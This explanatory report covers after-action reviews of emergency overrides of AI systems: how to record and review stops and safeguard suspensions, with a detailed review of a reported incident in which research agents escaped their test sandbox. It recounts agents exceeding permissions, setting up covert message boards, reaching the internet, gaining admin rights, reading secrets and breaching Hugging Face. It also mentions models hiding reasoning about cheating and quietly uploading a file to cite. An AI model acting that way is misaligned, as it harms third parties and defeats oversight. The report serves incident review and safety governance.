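# After-action review of emergency overrides of AI systems

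## What an emergency override is and why it needs its own review

In an emergency override, a person acts urgently and outside the normal procedure to stop an AI system, overrule its decision or suspend a safeguard on it. An after-action review is a structured examination of what people meant to happen in an event, what did happen, why the two differed and what to change. The US Army developed the method for training in the 1970s, and businesses and other public bodies have since adopted it.

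Reviewing emergency overrides has become more urgent as AI systems have moved from giving advice to taking action. In 2026, US legislators introduced several bills to ensure that such systems can be shut down. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Even with a working switch, it may be unclear who has the authority to use it. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the case of AI embedded in business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim that authority. After someone uses the switch, the organisation has to find out whether that was the right decision.

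### Stops, verdict overrides and safeguard suspensions

A stop halts, pauses or rolls back an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an example from air traffic control: when the risk looks severe, a controller can temporarily disable particular AI functions and return to manual procedures. In a verdict override, a person's decision replaces the system's, and the system keeps running. The same framework lists a much smaller step of this kind, in which the controller sets aside one AI recommendation and follows their own judgement. Software companies use verdict overrides too. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, explains that a reviewer there can force through a code change that an AI reviewer would block.

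A safeguard suspension disables or bypasses a check that normally constrains an AI system or access to it. Companies have published few such cases, so the following example is invented. A firm maintains its servers with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks using software tools. A person must approve each command before the agent runs it. At three in the morning, a fault takes down several hundred machines, and the engineer on call switches off the approval step so that the agent can restart them all at once.

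European law already provides for stops and verdict overrides. Under the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the powers of people who oversee high-risk systems include the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Neither provision covers switching off a safeguard.

Stopping a system and overriding its verdict carry different risks. A stop usually interrupts service. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could overnight disrupt the workflows built on it. A stop may also come too late to prevent an action the system has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a hypothetical agent that is halted after it has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through, so the business has to check. A verdict override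 exposes one decision to one person's error. If the system was right to object, the override may, for example, let code with a security hole go live.

Suspending a safeguard removes protection, but the loss can be hard to see because service often improves. In the invented case, the servers come back sooner, but every command the agent issues while the approval step is off runs unchecked, including commands unrelated to the outage. The risk therefore grows with the length of the suspension, which is not true of overruling a single verdict.

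Some AI systems are themselves safeguards, so stopping one removes a protection, though people generally don't think of it that way. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) mentions the brake assistant in trucks, which some drivers switch off even though it is there to prevent serious rear-end collisions. Reviewers do better to classify an override by what it removed than by which control someone used.

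### Break-glass procedures

Organisations that expect emergencies prepare a way to bypass their normal controls, usually called a break-glass procedure. Using it leaves a record, and somebody reviews that use afterwards. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits its engineers' access to its systems, traces the name to fire alarms with instructions to break the glass in an emergency. The comparison fits because the glass doesn't keep anyone from the alarm, but breaking it takes a deliberate act and leaves evidence.

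Barrett and colleagues describe a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. Engineers need it when, for example, a faulty update makes that system refuse legitimate users on a large scale, since nobody could otherwise get in to repair it. Because the mechanism is so powerful, the chapter recommends restricting it. In general, only the team responsible for keeping the service running should have it, and that team should test it regularly. For one type of network control, it should work only from designated rooms with extra physical security. Every use should be closely monitored.

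Medicine has used emergency overrides for at least two decades. The Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), an industry white paper, proposed them for cases where the normal login to a medical system fails or the operator cannot complete it. Hospitals and record exchanges also use them to let clinicians open patient files without standing permission. In New York, HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024) limits such access to medical emergencies, which it defines as cases where the patient needs immediate attention and trying to obtain consent would delay treatment and so increase the risk to life or health. The second condition is the useful one for AI systems. An override is an emergency measure only if the situation is urgent and waiting for the normal procedure would add to the harm.

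Britive's *Break Glass Account Management Best Practices* (2024), a vendor's guide, notes that some organisations use "break glass" more loosely, for any administrator account on a live system. The term then no longer marks an emergency, and a count of break-glass events is a poor measure of how many emergencies occurred. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* uses the narrower sense. It says teams should have their own fail-safes and call the central engineers to bypass normal processes only as a last resort.

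An emergency override can be improvised, as when someone pulls a network cable because no procedure exists. Improvised overrides are likely to leave the least complete records, which is a reason to review them more carefully.

### Emergencies and planned exemptions

A planned exemption from a safeguard differs from an emergency override because somebody approves it in advance, sets its limits and can arrange compensating measures (temporary checks that replace the missing safeguard). For example, developers may test a model without safety filters to learn the worst it can do, because a filter that refuses a dangerous request also hides whether the model could have carried it out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during cyber-security tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut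 Down* reports OpenAI's account that the agents were research systems with reduced safeguards.

People with authority have time to refuse an exemption, and a later review can compare how the test was conducted with the terms they approved. Nobody has that time with an emergency override, so the review afterwards is often the only scrutiny the decision gets.

An emergency can arise during an exemption. If agents leave their test environment and engineers halt them, the halt is a stop and needs its own review, whatever the organisation concludes about its decision to run the test. A team can also mislabel an exemption as an emergency. If it suspends the same check before every Friday release, it is using an exemption that nobody has approved.

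### The after-action review and its neighbours

Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, dates after-action reviews to the mid-1970s, when the Army wanted to capture lessons from simulated battles. Line officers took about a decade to accept them. During the Gulf War, small groups of soldiers held reviews unprompted, in foxholes and around vehicles. In Haiti, the Army built them into every phase of an operation for the first time. They remain part of doctrine. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced new guidance on reviews in combat and follow-up such as immediate retraining and revised operating procedures.

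Garvin gives four standard questions: what the group set out to do, what actually happened, why it happened, and what the group will do next time. He reports that Army guidelines allot about a quarter of the time to the first two questions together, a quarter to the third and half to the last. Army texts word the questions differently. In the third step of the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), participants decide what was right or wrong with the performance, measured against the commander's intent and set standards. The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports* keeps the question of cause and splits the last question in two, so that participants consider both how to reinforce successes and how to remedy deficiencies. Reviewers of an override have to explain why the engineer acted and also judge whether the act was sound.

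For the invented outage, the answers to these questions might be as follows. A person was supposed to approve every command, and the firm had no rule about who could suspend that step. The engineer switched it off at 3.10, the servers were back at 3.40, and somebody switched it on again at nine. The engineer suspended it because approving several hundred restarts one by one would have taken hours. For next time, the firm could build a bulk approval that covers only restarts. The answers also show that the safeguard stayed off for more than five hours after the need had passed, which the engineer's own account might have left out.

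Garvin observes that many groups outside the Army skip the first two questions and start with diagnosis. They then argue without agreed facts or an agreed standard. The Army has an advantage because it defines its objectives precisely. Garvin's example is to hit a tank moving at 20 miles per hour, at night, from 2,000 yards, with an 80 per cent success rate. Few organisations have an objective this exact for an AI override, and they can't answer the first question unless they have written down beforehand what counts as an emergency.

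The method's effectiveness is less certain than its reputation suggests. Garvin's evidence is a set of cases. In one, soldiers collecting guns in Haiti held three reviews and changed their approach after each. They first put dogs at the front, then gave a woman command of one unit, then visited people at home instead of confronting them in the street. After each change, they got more cooperation or collected more weapons. The case is a persuasive illustration, but no other unit did the same work without reviews, so we cannot tell how much the reviews contributed.

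Three other kinds of inquiry overlap with the after-action review, and organisations may assume that one of them already covers overrides.

A software postmortem is a written account of an outage or other failure, its causes, and the repairs to make. Google's *Emergency Response* describes the kind of event that leads to one. Engineers pushed a configuration change worldwide that made many systems crash repeatedly, and some of the engineers on call moved to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. A postmortem mainly covers the faulty change and treats the backup access as a detail of the response. An override review examines whether the engineers needed that access, what else it let them reach, and when it ended. People also write postmortems only after something goes wrong, so they don't write one when an override prevents the failure.

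A compliance auditor checks whether people followed the rules. Barrett and colleagues say the main purpose of auditing access is to detect incorrect use of authorisation. This fits overrides poorly, because an override departs from the normal rule by definition. If the person filled in the break-glass form correctly, the auditor may have nothing to report, even if the bypass was unnecessary. The distinction between a compliance audit and an after-action review is less clear at Google, where some teams go through the past week's break-glass events together at a regular meeting.

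An accident investigation begins after serious harm, so an override that ends well never triggers one. The investigators usually come from outside the operating team, treat the people involved as witnesses and may work for months to establish a cause. Few overrides warrant that much effort. An after-action review takes little enough effort to hold after every override, and the participants do much of the analysis themselves. The Army's 2013 guide warns against letting the review turn into a critique, because a critique gives only one viewpoint and discourages open discussion.

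### Why review an override that worked

The most obvious reason to review an override that ended well is that the outcome may have been luck. In the invented outage, the agent restarted the servers and did nothing else. A safe agent could have produced that outcome, but so could an agent that would have deleted a database if the fault had been slightly different. Reviewers can tell the two apart only by examining what the agent could have done during those hours. As Garvin notes, successes are also far harder to diagnose than failures, because a performance that meets the standard offers few clues to its causes.

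A successful override may also hide a defect in the normal route. Barrett and colleagues write that when a task requires break-glass access, engineers often need to build a safer way to do it within the ordinary system. The defect can also be an overly broad restriction. The American Medical Association's *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* recommends that health systems stop requiring the procedure for all their employees' records and keep it only for employees who have asked for the restriction. For an AI system, the equivalent is a filter or automated reviewer that blocks harmless work. Each override fixes only the case at hand, and unless somebody reviews the cases together, the people who could correct the system never learn of its errors.

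An override that nobody questions also sets a precedent, because colleagues learn from it what the organisation will tolerate. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values auditing, audits can become a formality and break-glass use can become routine. Sociologists call the wider pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety rule come to seem normal because earlier ones did no visible harm.

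### Convenience and fear

A review has to guard against people failing to use an override when they need it, as well as against overuse. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let the automated process run on, because stopping can bring a costly interruption and a slow restart. The result is a missed override, a case in which an override was available and warranted but nobody used it. Missed overrides do not appear in a log of overrides, so an organisation that reviews only the log will find overuse but not these cases.

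Measures that deter unjustified overrides can also deter justified ones. *From Legislation to Practice* reports on a hospital that put a break-glass barrier in front of patients' genetic reports. The hospital expected that only users with a real need would go on to open a report, and its user logs indicate that the barrier kept out more unauthorised people. But the logs don't show why someone turned back, so a clinician who had a genuine need but feared having to justify the access would look the same in them as a curious colleague.

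If an engineer who stopped a system in good faith has to spend the next month defending the decision, colleagues will hesitate to stop one next time, but they will hesitate too little if nobody asks any questions. Garvin describes how the Army bars superiors from later holding mistakes admitted in a review against soldiers, but treats concealment harshly. One officer told him that hiding a fact had become "death to your career". Rules about blame don't make stopping a system less disruptive, but design can help. The *Intervenability* paper proposes controls that keep the system active in the background while a person takes over, so that it can resume immediately without a restart.

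## The record an override must leave

Reviewers work from the override record, which is their evidence of who overrode what, when, why, and for how long, and of what happened in the meantime. They can also interview the people involved, but an engineer who has spent the night on an emergency will misremember parts of it, and knowing how it ended may also distort the engineer's account.

The following case is invented. A company uses an AI agent to install security patches on its servers, and an automated monitor must approve each action first. During an intrusion the monitor goes down, so the agent can't act. At 02:10 an engineer suspends the monitor for 90 minutes and personally watches the agent. The agent patches 40 servers, and the threat has ended by 03:40. But nobody restores the monitor until 09:00, and meanwhile the agent makes 12 changes unrelated to the intrusion.

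### Before the override

The declared reason matters most at this stage because nobody can recover it later. At 02:10 the engineer knows that an intruder is active and the monitor is down, but doesn't know whether patching will work. An explanation written at noon will draw on everything people have learned since. Reviewers first need to establish what people meant to happen, and from that later explanation they would describe what did happen instead. The reason has to cover both conditions for an emergency, urgency and the harm of waiting, so "urgent fix" is incomplete because it leaves out the harm of waiting.

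The record should name the person who acted and the person who approved the override. If several engineers share an emergency account, its log shows only that someone with the password used it, so reviewers don't know whom to ask about the decision. Britive recommends that, where possible, different people request, approve and use emergency access, and that organisations log the approval as well as the use. At night there may be only one person available. If nobody approved the override, the record should state this, because a blank could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in. The record should also state what the approver allowed, so that reviewers can tell whether the engineer exceeded the permission or the permission was too broad, since these problems need different fixes.

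The record should next identify the safeguard and the scope of the override, meaning the systems and actions it covers. The scope needs two entries, one for what the engineer intends to free from the check (the intended scope) and one for what the switch actually frees (the technical scope), which may be much more. In the patching case, the engineer wanted to let the agent patch 40 servers, but suspending the monitor let it do anything its permissions allowed. Reviewers need both entries to explain why events departed from the plan. If they know only the intended scope, they may blame the agent for the 12 extra changes, and if they know only the technical scope, they may conclude that someone authorised them.

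The start time and the expiry (when the override should end) let reviewers measure an overrun. The monitor was off for six hours and 50 minutes, and without the 90-minute limit, reviewers could not tell that five hours and 20 minutes of this was unplanned.

The last item is the compensating measure. An entry such as "watched by hand" could mean that the engineer read every command before it ran, or that they glanced at a dashboard now and then. The record should state what the engineer could see, whether they could halt the agent, and when they stopped watching, so that reviewers can judge how much protection remained.

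An engineer facing an intruder can't fill in a long form, and requiring one will push people towards improvised bypasses. Software can automatically record who started the override, which safeguard it affects and when it began. The engineer then has to type only a one-sentence explanation and choose a duration, and can complete the rest of the record after the emergency.

### During and after the override

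The record must cover the agent's actions as well as the engineer's and continue until restoration, even if the emergency ends sooner. The engineer's summary would probably leave out the 12 other changes, which only a full log would show. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

The record of a stop needs separate times for the alert, the first human look, the decision, the order to stop and the moment the system actually stopped. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training bypassed the company's network filtering to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* adds that staff took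 two and a half hours to cut off the run. Most of the delay therefore came after a person had started to look. With separate times, reviewers can tell whether staff were slow to decide or the system was slow to stop, which call for different changes.

The restoration entry should state when the safeguard was restored, who restored it, and how that person confirmed it was working. A monitor can be switched on and still fail to block anything. If nobody checked, reviewers can't establish when the unprotected period ended.

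Fixed fields also let reviewers compare overrides. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between reconstructing the causes of one incident and looking for patterns across many, and warns that collecting information does not by itself produce learning. Free-text accounts may be enough to reconstruct one incident, but finding patterns requires being able to count, for instance, how many overrides ran past their expiry.

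### Guidance on emergency access

Most published guidance on emergency access covers people who need to get into ordinary computer systems. The follow-up it calls for varies.

The US HIPAA Security Rule, as issued in 2003, requires health organisations to have a procedure for obtaining electronic patient data in an emergency. Separate provisions require them to record activity in their systems and review those records regularly. The rule doesn't single out emergency access for review, so a hospital could comply without ever discussing a particular case of it.

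Microsoft advises organizations to alert other administrators when someone signs in with an emergency access account. A team should then establish whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check the logs to see what the person did. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, concentrates on preparing a way in for when the normal login service fails, with logging and alerts when someone uses it. The weekly meetings that Barrett and colleagues describe at some Google teams come closest to an after-action review.

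This guidance transfers well to recording who acted, who approved and when, but less well to recording what happened next, because it assumes that the person with emergency access does the work. When an engineer suspends a safeguard on an AI agent, the log of the engineer's account may contain a single command, while the agent carries out hundreds. An organisation could follow the guidance exactly and still know almost nothing about what the agent did while the safeguard was suspended.

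### What an AI system adds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of the missing evidence. It proposes that incidents arise from how developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how it noticed, understood, decided or acted. It then lists the information an investigator needs to test each explanation. The paper covers harmful incidents, but reviewers of a successful override need much the same information.

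**Version and instructions.** Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to identify the exact model and system version. A version number isn't enough, because a developer can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model, for example by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions supplied with every use. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The override record therefore needs the text of the system prompt at the time of the override and a log of recent changes to the software around the model.

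The record must also include the material the agent read while working, because an agent can pick up instructions from it. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation in which it told a model working on a public benchmark to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model did that. A reviewer who had only the company's instruction would conclude that the model had simply disobeyed. Reading the benchmark's text as well would let the reviewer identify a conflict between two instructions, which the company might be able to prevent.

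**Tool calls** are the agent's requests to other software, such as a command to restart a server. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after each call. In the patching case, a record of each server's earlier state would show what the 12 changes altered and help someone reverse them. Failed attempts belong in the log too, because if the agent tried to delete a database but lacked permission, the servers would look the same as if it had never tried.

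**Reasoning text.** Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this text may explain why the agent moved on from the intrusion to other work. It is useful evidence but weak on its own. Ezell and colleagues caution that the text doesn't always match the process that produced the action, and they cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which omits it. Reviewers should check the reasoning against evidence the model didn't write. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company does this when monitoring sensitive work, using an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

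A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent on a long task may summarise its earlier work to make room. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes investigator agents that read the available transcripts across several context windows. A company that saved only the last window would have the agent's own summary instead of the original record of events at 02:10.

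**Monitor status.** The record should show which monitoring checks ran, on what share of the agent's activity, and between what times, because a lack of alerts is informative only if monitors were running. Diario TI reports that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. An entry reading "monitor on" would not be enough, because coverage can be partial. In the system OpenAI described in October, lightweight classifiers screen some of the traffic first, and only what they flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest, goes on to closer review.

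This evidence may disappear before anyone reviews it. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an investigation requires. An organisation that uses another company's model is safest requesting that extension on the day of the override. Because the full logs may contain personal data, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators.

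### Replaying the event

An engineer can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by giving the program the same input. A language model can act differently on the same input because it generally chooses each piece of text at random from a weighted list. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favors the most likely choices, and the random seed fixes the sequence of draws. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for both, along with the same model version and running environment, and note that investigators may need access to proprietary parts of the system.

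Small variations add up over a long task. If an agent takes fifty steps and has a 98 per cent chance at each one of repeating what it did the first time, it will reproduce the whole run only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). The surroundings will also have changed. In the patching case, the intruder has gone and the servers are already patched, so a faithful rerun would need a copy of the network as it was at 02:10. Because a single rerun in which the agent behaves well proves little, a reviewer would have to repeat it many times and report how often the agent strayed.

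Testing a safeguard is easier, because the recorded actions can stay fixed. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI found no published independent validation. The test shows whether the monitors would have detected these particular actions, but not what the agents would do on another occasion. The company in the patching case could likewise feed the agent's logged actions to the repaired monitor and see which of the 12 it would have blocked.

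### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that use its models for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers model training, evaluation and data processing, among other work. Each job gets an identifier. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link any job involving agents to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe. The software that runs the model checks the identifier with Control Room before it answers a request. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests until the service recovers.

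These are OpenAI's own claims. Clubic points out that no independent body has published a verification, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has given no figures for how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops followed false alarms. The 35 seconds start when the order reaches Control Room, so the figure excludes any time people spend deciding.

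Refusing every request on failure is cautious, but one fault could halt research across the company and put engineers under pressure to let the models answer without the check. It isn't clear from public accounts whether OpenAI has a procedure for bypassing the check. Raj, Clubic and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* all describe the refusal rule, and none mentions an authorised way round it. Clubic reports that OpenAI continuously runs agents and scripts to find model-running software started without Control Room, whether by mistake or maliciously.

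A record of such a bypass would have to sit outside Control Room, because Control Room might be down. Besides the usual fields, it would need to list the identifiers and safety cases of the jobs that received output without a check, and the jobs that someone had already stopped. As ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains, a stop leaves the job's own code running, and that code can keep requesting output. If an engineer removed the check for every job, a job that a colleague had stopped as dangerous an hour earlier could start receiving output again. The scripts that search for unchecked software should also detect the bypass. If someone silences their alarms, that is a second safeguard suspension and needs its own entry.

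### A completed record

The table gives a full record for the invented patching case. It adds role names and some smaller details to the account above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declared reason | Written at 02:09: "Intruder moving between unpatched servers. Monitor down, so agent can't patch. By hand this would take until morning." |
| Person | On-call engineer, using a personal account |
| Approver | Incident lead, by phone at 02:08 |
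| Safeguard | The monitor's approval of each action by the agent |
| Intended scope | Security patches on forty exposed servers |
| Technical scope | Everything the agent's permissions allow, on all company servers |
| Start | 02:10 |
| Expiry | 03:40, with no automatic cut-off |
| Compensating measure | Engineer reads commands as they run and can halt the agent; ends at 03:40 |
| Agent and instructions | Model version, settings, system prompt and the engineer's request, all saved as they stood at 02:10 |
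| Agent's actions, 02:10 to 03:40 | Forty servers patched |
| Agent's actions, 03:40 to 09:00 | 12 unrelated changes, each logged with the server's earlier state |
| Reasoning text | Complete from 02:10 to 09:00, across all context windows |
| Monitor status | Down from 01:55, suspended from 02:10, no checks until 09:00 |
| Restoration | 09:00, by the day-shift engineer, who confirmed that the monitor blocked a test command |
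| Log retention | At 09:30 the company asked the model's supplier to keep all logs until the review is complete |

The engineer stopped watching at the planned expiry, but the suspension continued because nothing ended it automatically. For the next five hours and 20 minutes, neither a person nor the monitor checked what the agent did, and all 12 unrelated changes date from that period. Whether the engineer was right to suspend the monitor is a separate question that depends on what the engineer knew at 02:10.

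## What the review examines

With the record in hand, reviewers can work through six questions:

1. What emergency did people perceive, and on what evidence?
2. Was the normal route available to them?
3. What did they stop or suspend, and how widely?
4. What did people and the AI system do in the interval?
5. When did the emergency end, and when did normal controls return?
6. What earlier signs existed, and who knew of them?

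Reviewers first ask what people perceived, before later facts can influence their accounts. They leave the earlier signs until last because a sign is hard to recognise before they know what it pointed to. The same questions apply when nobody used an override. In that case, reviewers examine the decision to carry on and the time from that decision until somebody acted.

### Human decisions in the Hugging Face incident

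Several decisions by staff also affected how the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face unfolded, though most accounts concentrate on what OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI has published enough about those decisions to try the six questions on a real case.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the incident back to training runs in May, when agents began to leave messages for one another on Artifactory and to reach the internet through it, although OpenAI had not intended either. The table lists the main events from then on, with times in UTC.

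| Date | Events | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team notices some of this; OpenAI describes no response |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory; a security tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity | Staff take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
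| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July | Staff resume cyber-security evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI describes no response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |
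| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to the break-in | Staff inform Hugging Face and block ExploitGym from running |

### What staff perceived

Reviewers need the evidence responders had at the time, including its gaps. The alert of 27 June concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff then gave their advice. OpenAI doesn't explain why they gave it. Finding the source may have seemed enough to explain the alert, since people expect agents in a hacking test to hack. If so, a reviewer would want to know whether anyone checked that the agents were still attacking only what the test allowed.

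It is also unclear how much the responders understood. According to OpenAI, they linked the activity to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. Read literally, this means they recognised the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI published that sentence in August and may have included facts that investigators learned later. OpenAI hasn't published any notes made on the day, which would show what the responders knew at the time. They probably didn't know that the agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the evening before, since OpenAI says staff found evidence of this only on 5 July.

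On 5 July, staff understood the problem as a compromised service. They found an unauthorised user account and altered settings, and they closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. Staff therefore repaired the damage to Artifactory but did not examine how the agents were cooperating. By the afternoon of 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

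In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the technical report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes the models at some length but not the employees. The public can therefore read more about why agents attacked Hugging Face than about why staff let the evaluation continue. The technical report mentions the advice of 27 June in its body but not in its table of key events. The companion post omits the advice entirely, so someone who read only the post would think that the first security response came on 5 July.

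### Whether the normal route was available

When an engineer suspends a safeguard, reviewers ask whether the engineer could have waited for ordinary approval. For an emergency stop, they ask who could normally end a run, whether the staff on duty could reach that person, and whether the staff had the technical means to halt the system.

OpenAI doesn't make clear who had the authority to stop the run. The on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, so the decision may have belonged to someone else, such as the team running the evaluation, or the run may have continued without anyone making a separate decision. The company's later plans suggest that authority was unclear and that responders lacked adequate tools. OpenAI intends to clarify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, and it is developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by type across the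 company. It doesn't say whether either problem affected the advice in June.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, describes how the company detects, triages and investigates critical safety incidents. OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face incident don't show whether anyone considered treating the 27 June alert as one. If staff considered this and decided the alert didn't qualify, reviewers should examine the criteria. If nobody considered it, the criteria may be fine and the problem may be how on-call staff learn about them.

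### What staff stopped, and how widely

Reviewers compare what people halted with what was causing the harm, because a stop can leave part of the cause in place. On 5 July, staff took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI describes no change to the model at that point. The research model that drove most of the later break-in had trained while the message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced such improvised communication. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages but did not remove whatever the model had learned. It's also unclear how far the stop reached, because OpenAI gives the date on which cyber-security evaluations resumed, but not when they had stopped, who ordered the stop, or whether training continued in the meantime.

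The stop that began on 19 July grew in stages. Staff halted the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones. By 23 July, they had reported every job using that family of research models as shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July, staff shut down one more saved version from the same family. They had missed it because it handled little traffic, or had simply overlooked it. A reviewer who relied on the 23 July report would date the full shutdown six days too early, which is a reason to check independently that everything on the list has stopped.

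ExploitGym ran under a planned exemption from the safeguards that OpenAI gives customers, and reviewers still need to know how much protection the exemption removed. OpenAI later tested this by running the models in ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own result, and the test doesn't prove that these safeguards would have prevented the July break-in. The method is still useful because any organisation that can safely repeat a task can compare the system's behaviour with and without the missing safeguard.

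### What people and agents did in the interval

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI records the agents' actions in that period to the minute. The agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the company's cloud systems, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account on Artifactory. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours later.

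The published timeline contains nothing about the responders between 12:03 and 17:37. They may have spent most of that time understanding the alert, looking for someone with authority, or finding a way to halt the runs. Each problem would need a different remedy, but the published times don't show which one took the most time. The delay also did measurable harm, since the agents reached the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

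During the longer interval, from the restart on 7 July to the alert on 19 July, OpenAI could have learned of the break-in from outside. Hugging Face disclosed its incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had affected its data. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone then asked if its own agents could be responsible. Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

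### When the emergency ended and controls returned

Reviewers should ask what evidence people had that the emergency was over. The rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 on 6 July. At 12:56, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Staff could have read these failures as proof that the new restrictions worked, or as a warning that something was still trying to get out. OpenAI does not identify the source of the attempts or anyone who saw them before evaluations resumed. Agents got through at 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations restarted.

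In the patching case, the monitor came back hours after the threat ended. At OpenAI, work resumed while the danger remained, because staff had repaired one weakness and the agents found others. Even under "normal controls", these evaluations lacked monitoring of model reasoning, both before and after the outage. The review should therefore list which controls returned.

### Earlier signs and who knew of them

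Some warning signs are logged but not read, and others reach a person who doesn't act on them. Better monitoring fixes only the first problem.

The earliest known sign at OpenAI was a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone noticed it at the time. Another sign was in the results of ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. Those unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A team that had looked at them beforehand could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't complete.

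An internal team did see other signs in late May, when it observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists further misbehaviour that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. In one case, a model looking up earnings figures for a Californian county used an exposed access key without authorisation. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source, and didn't tell the user. Neither case was directly connected to ExploitGym, but in both the model did more than it was permitted to do in order to finish a task.

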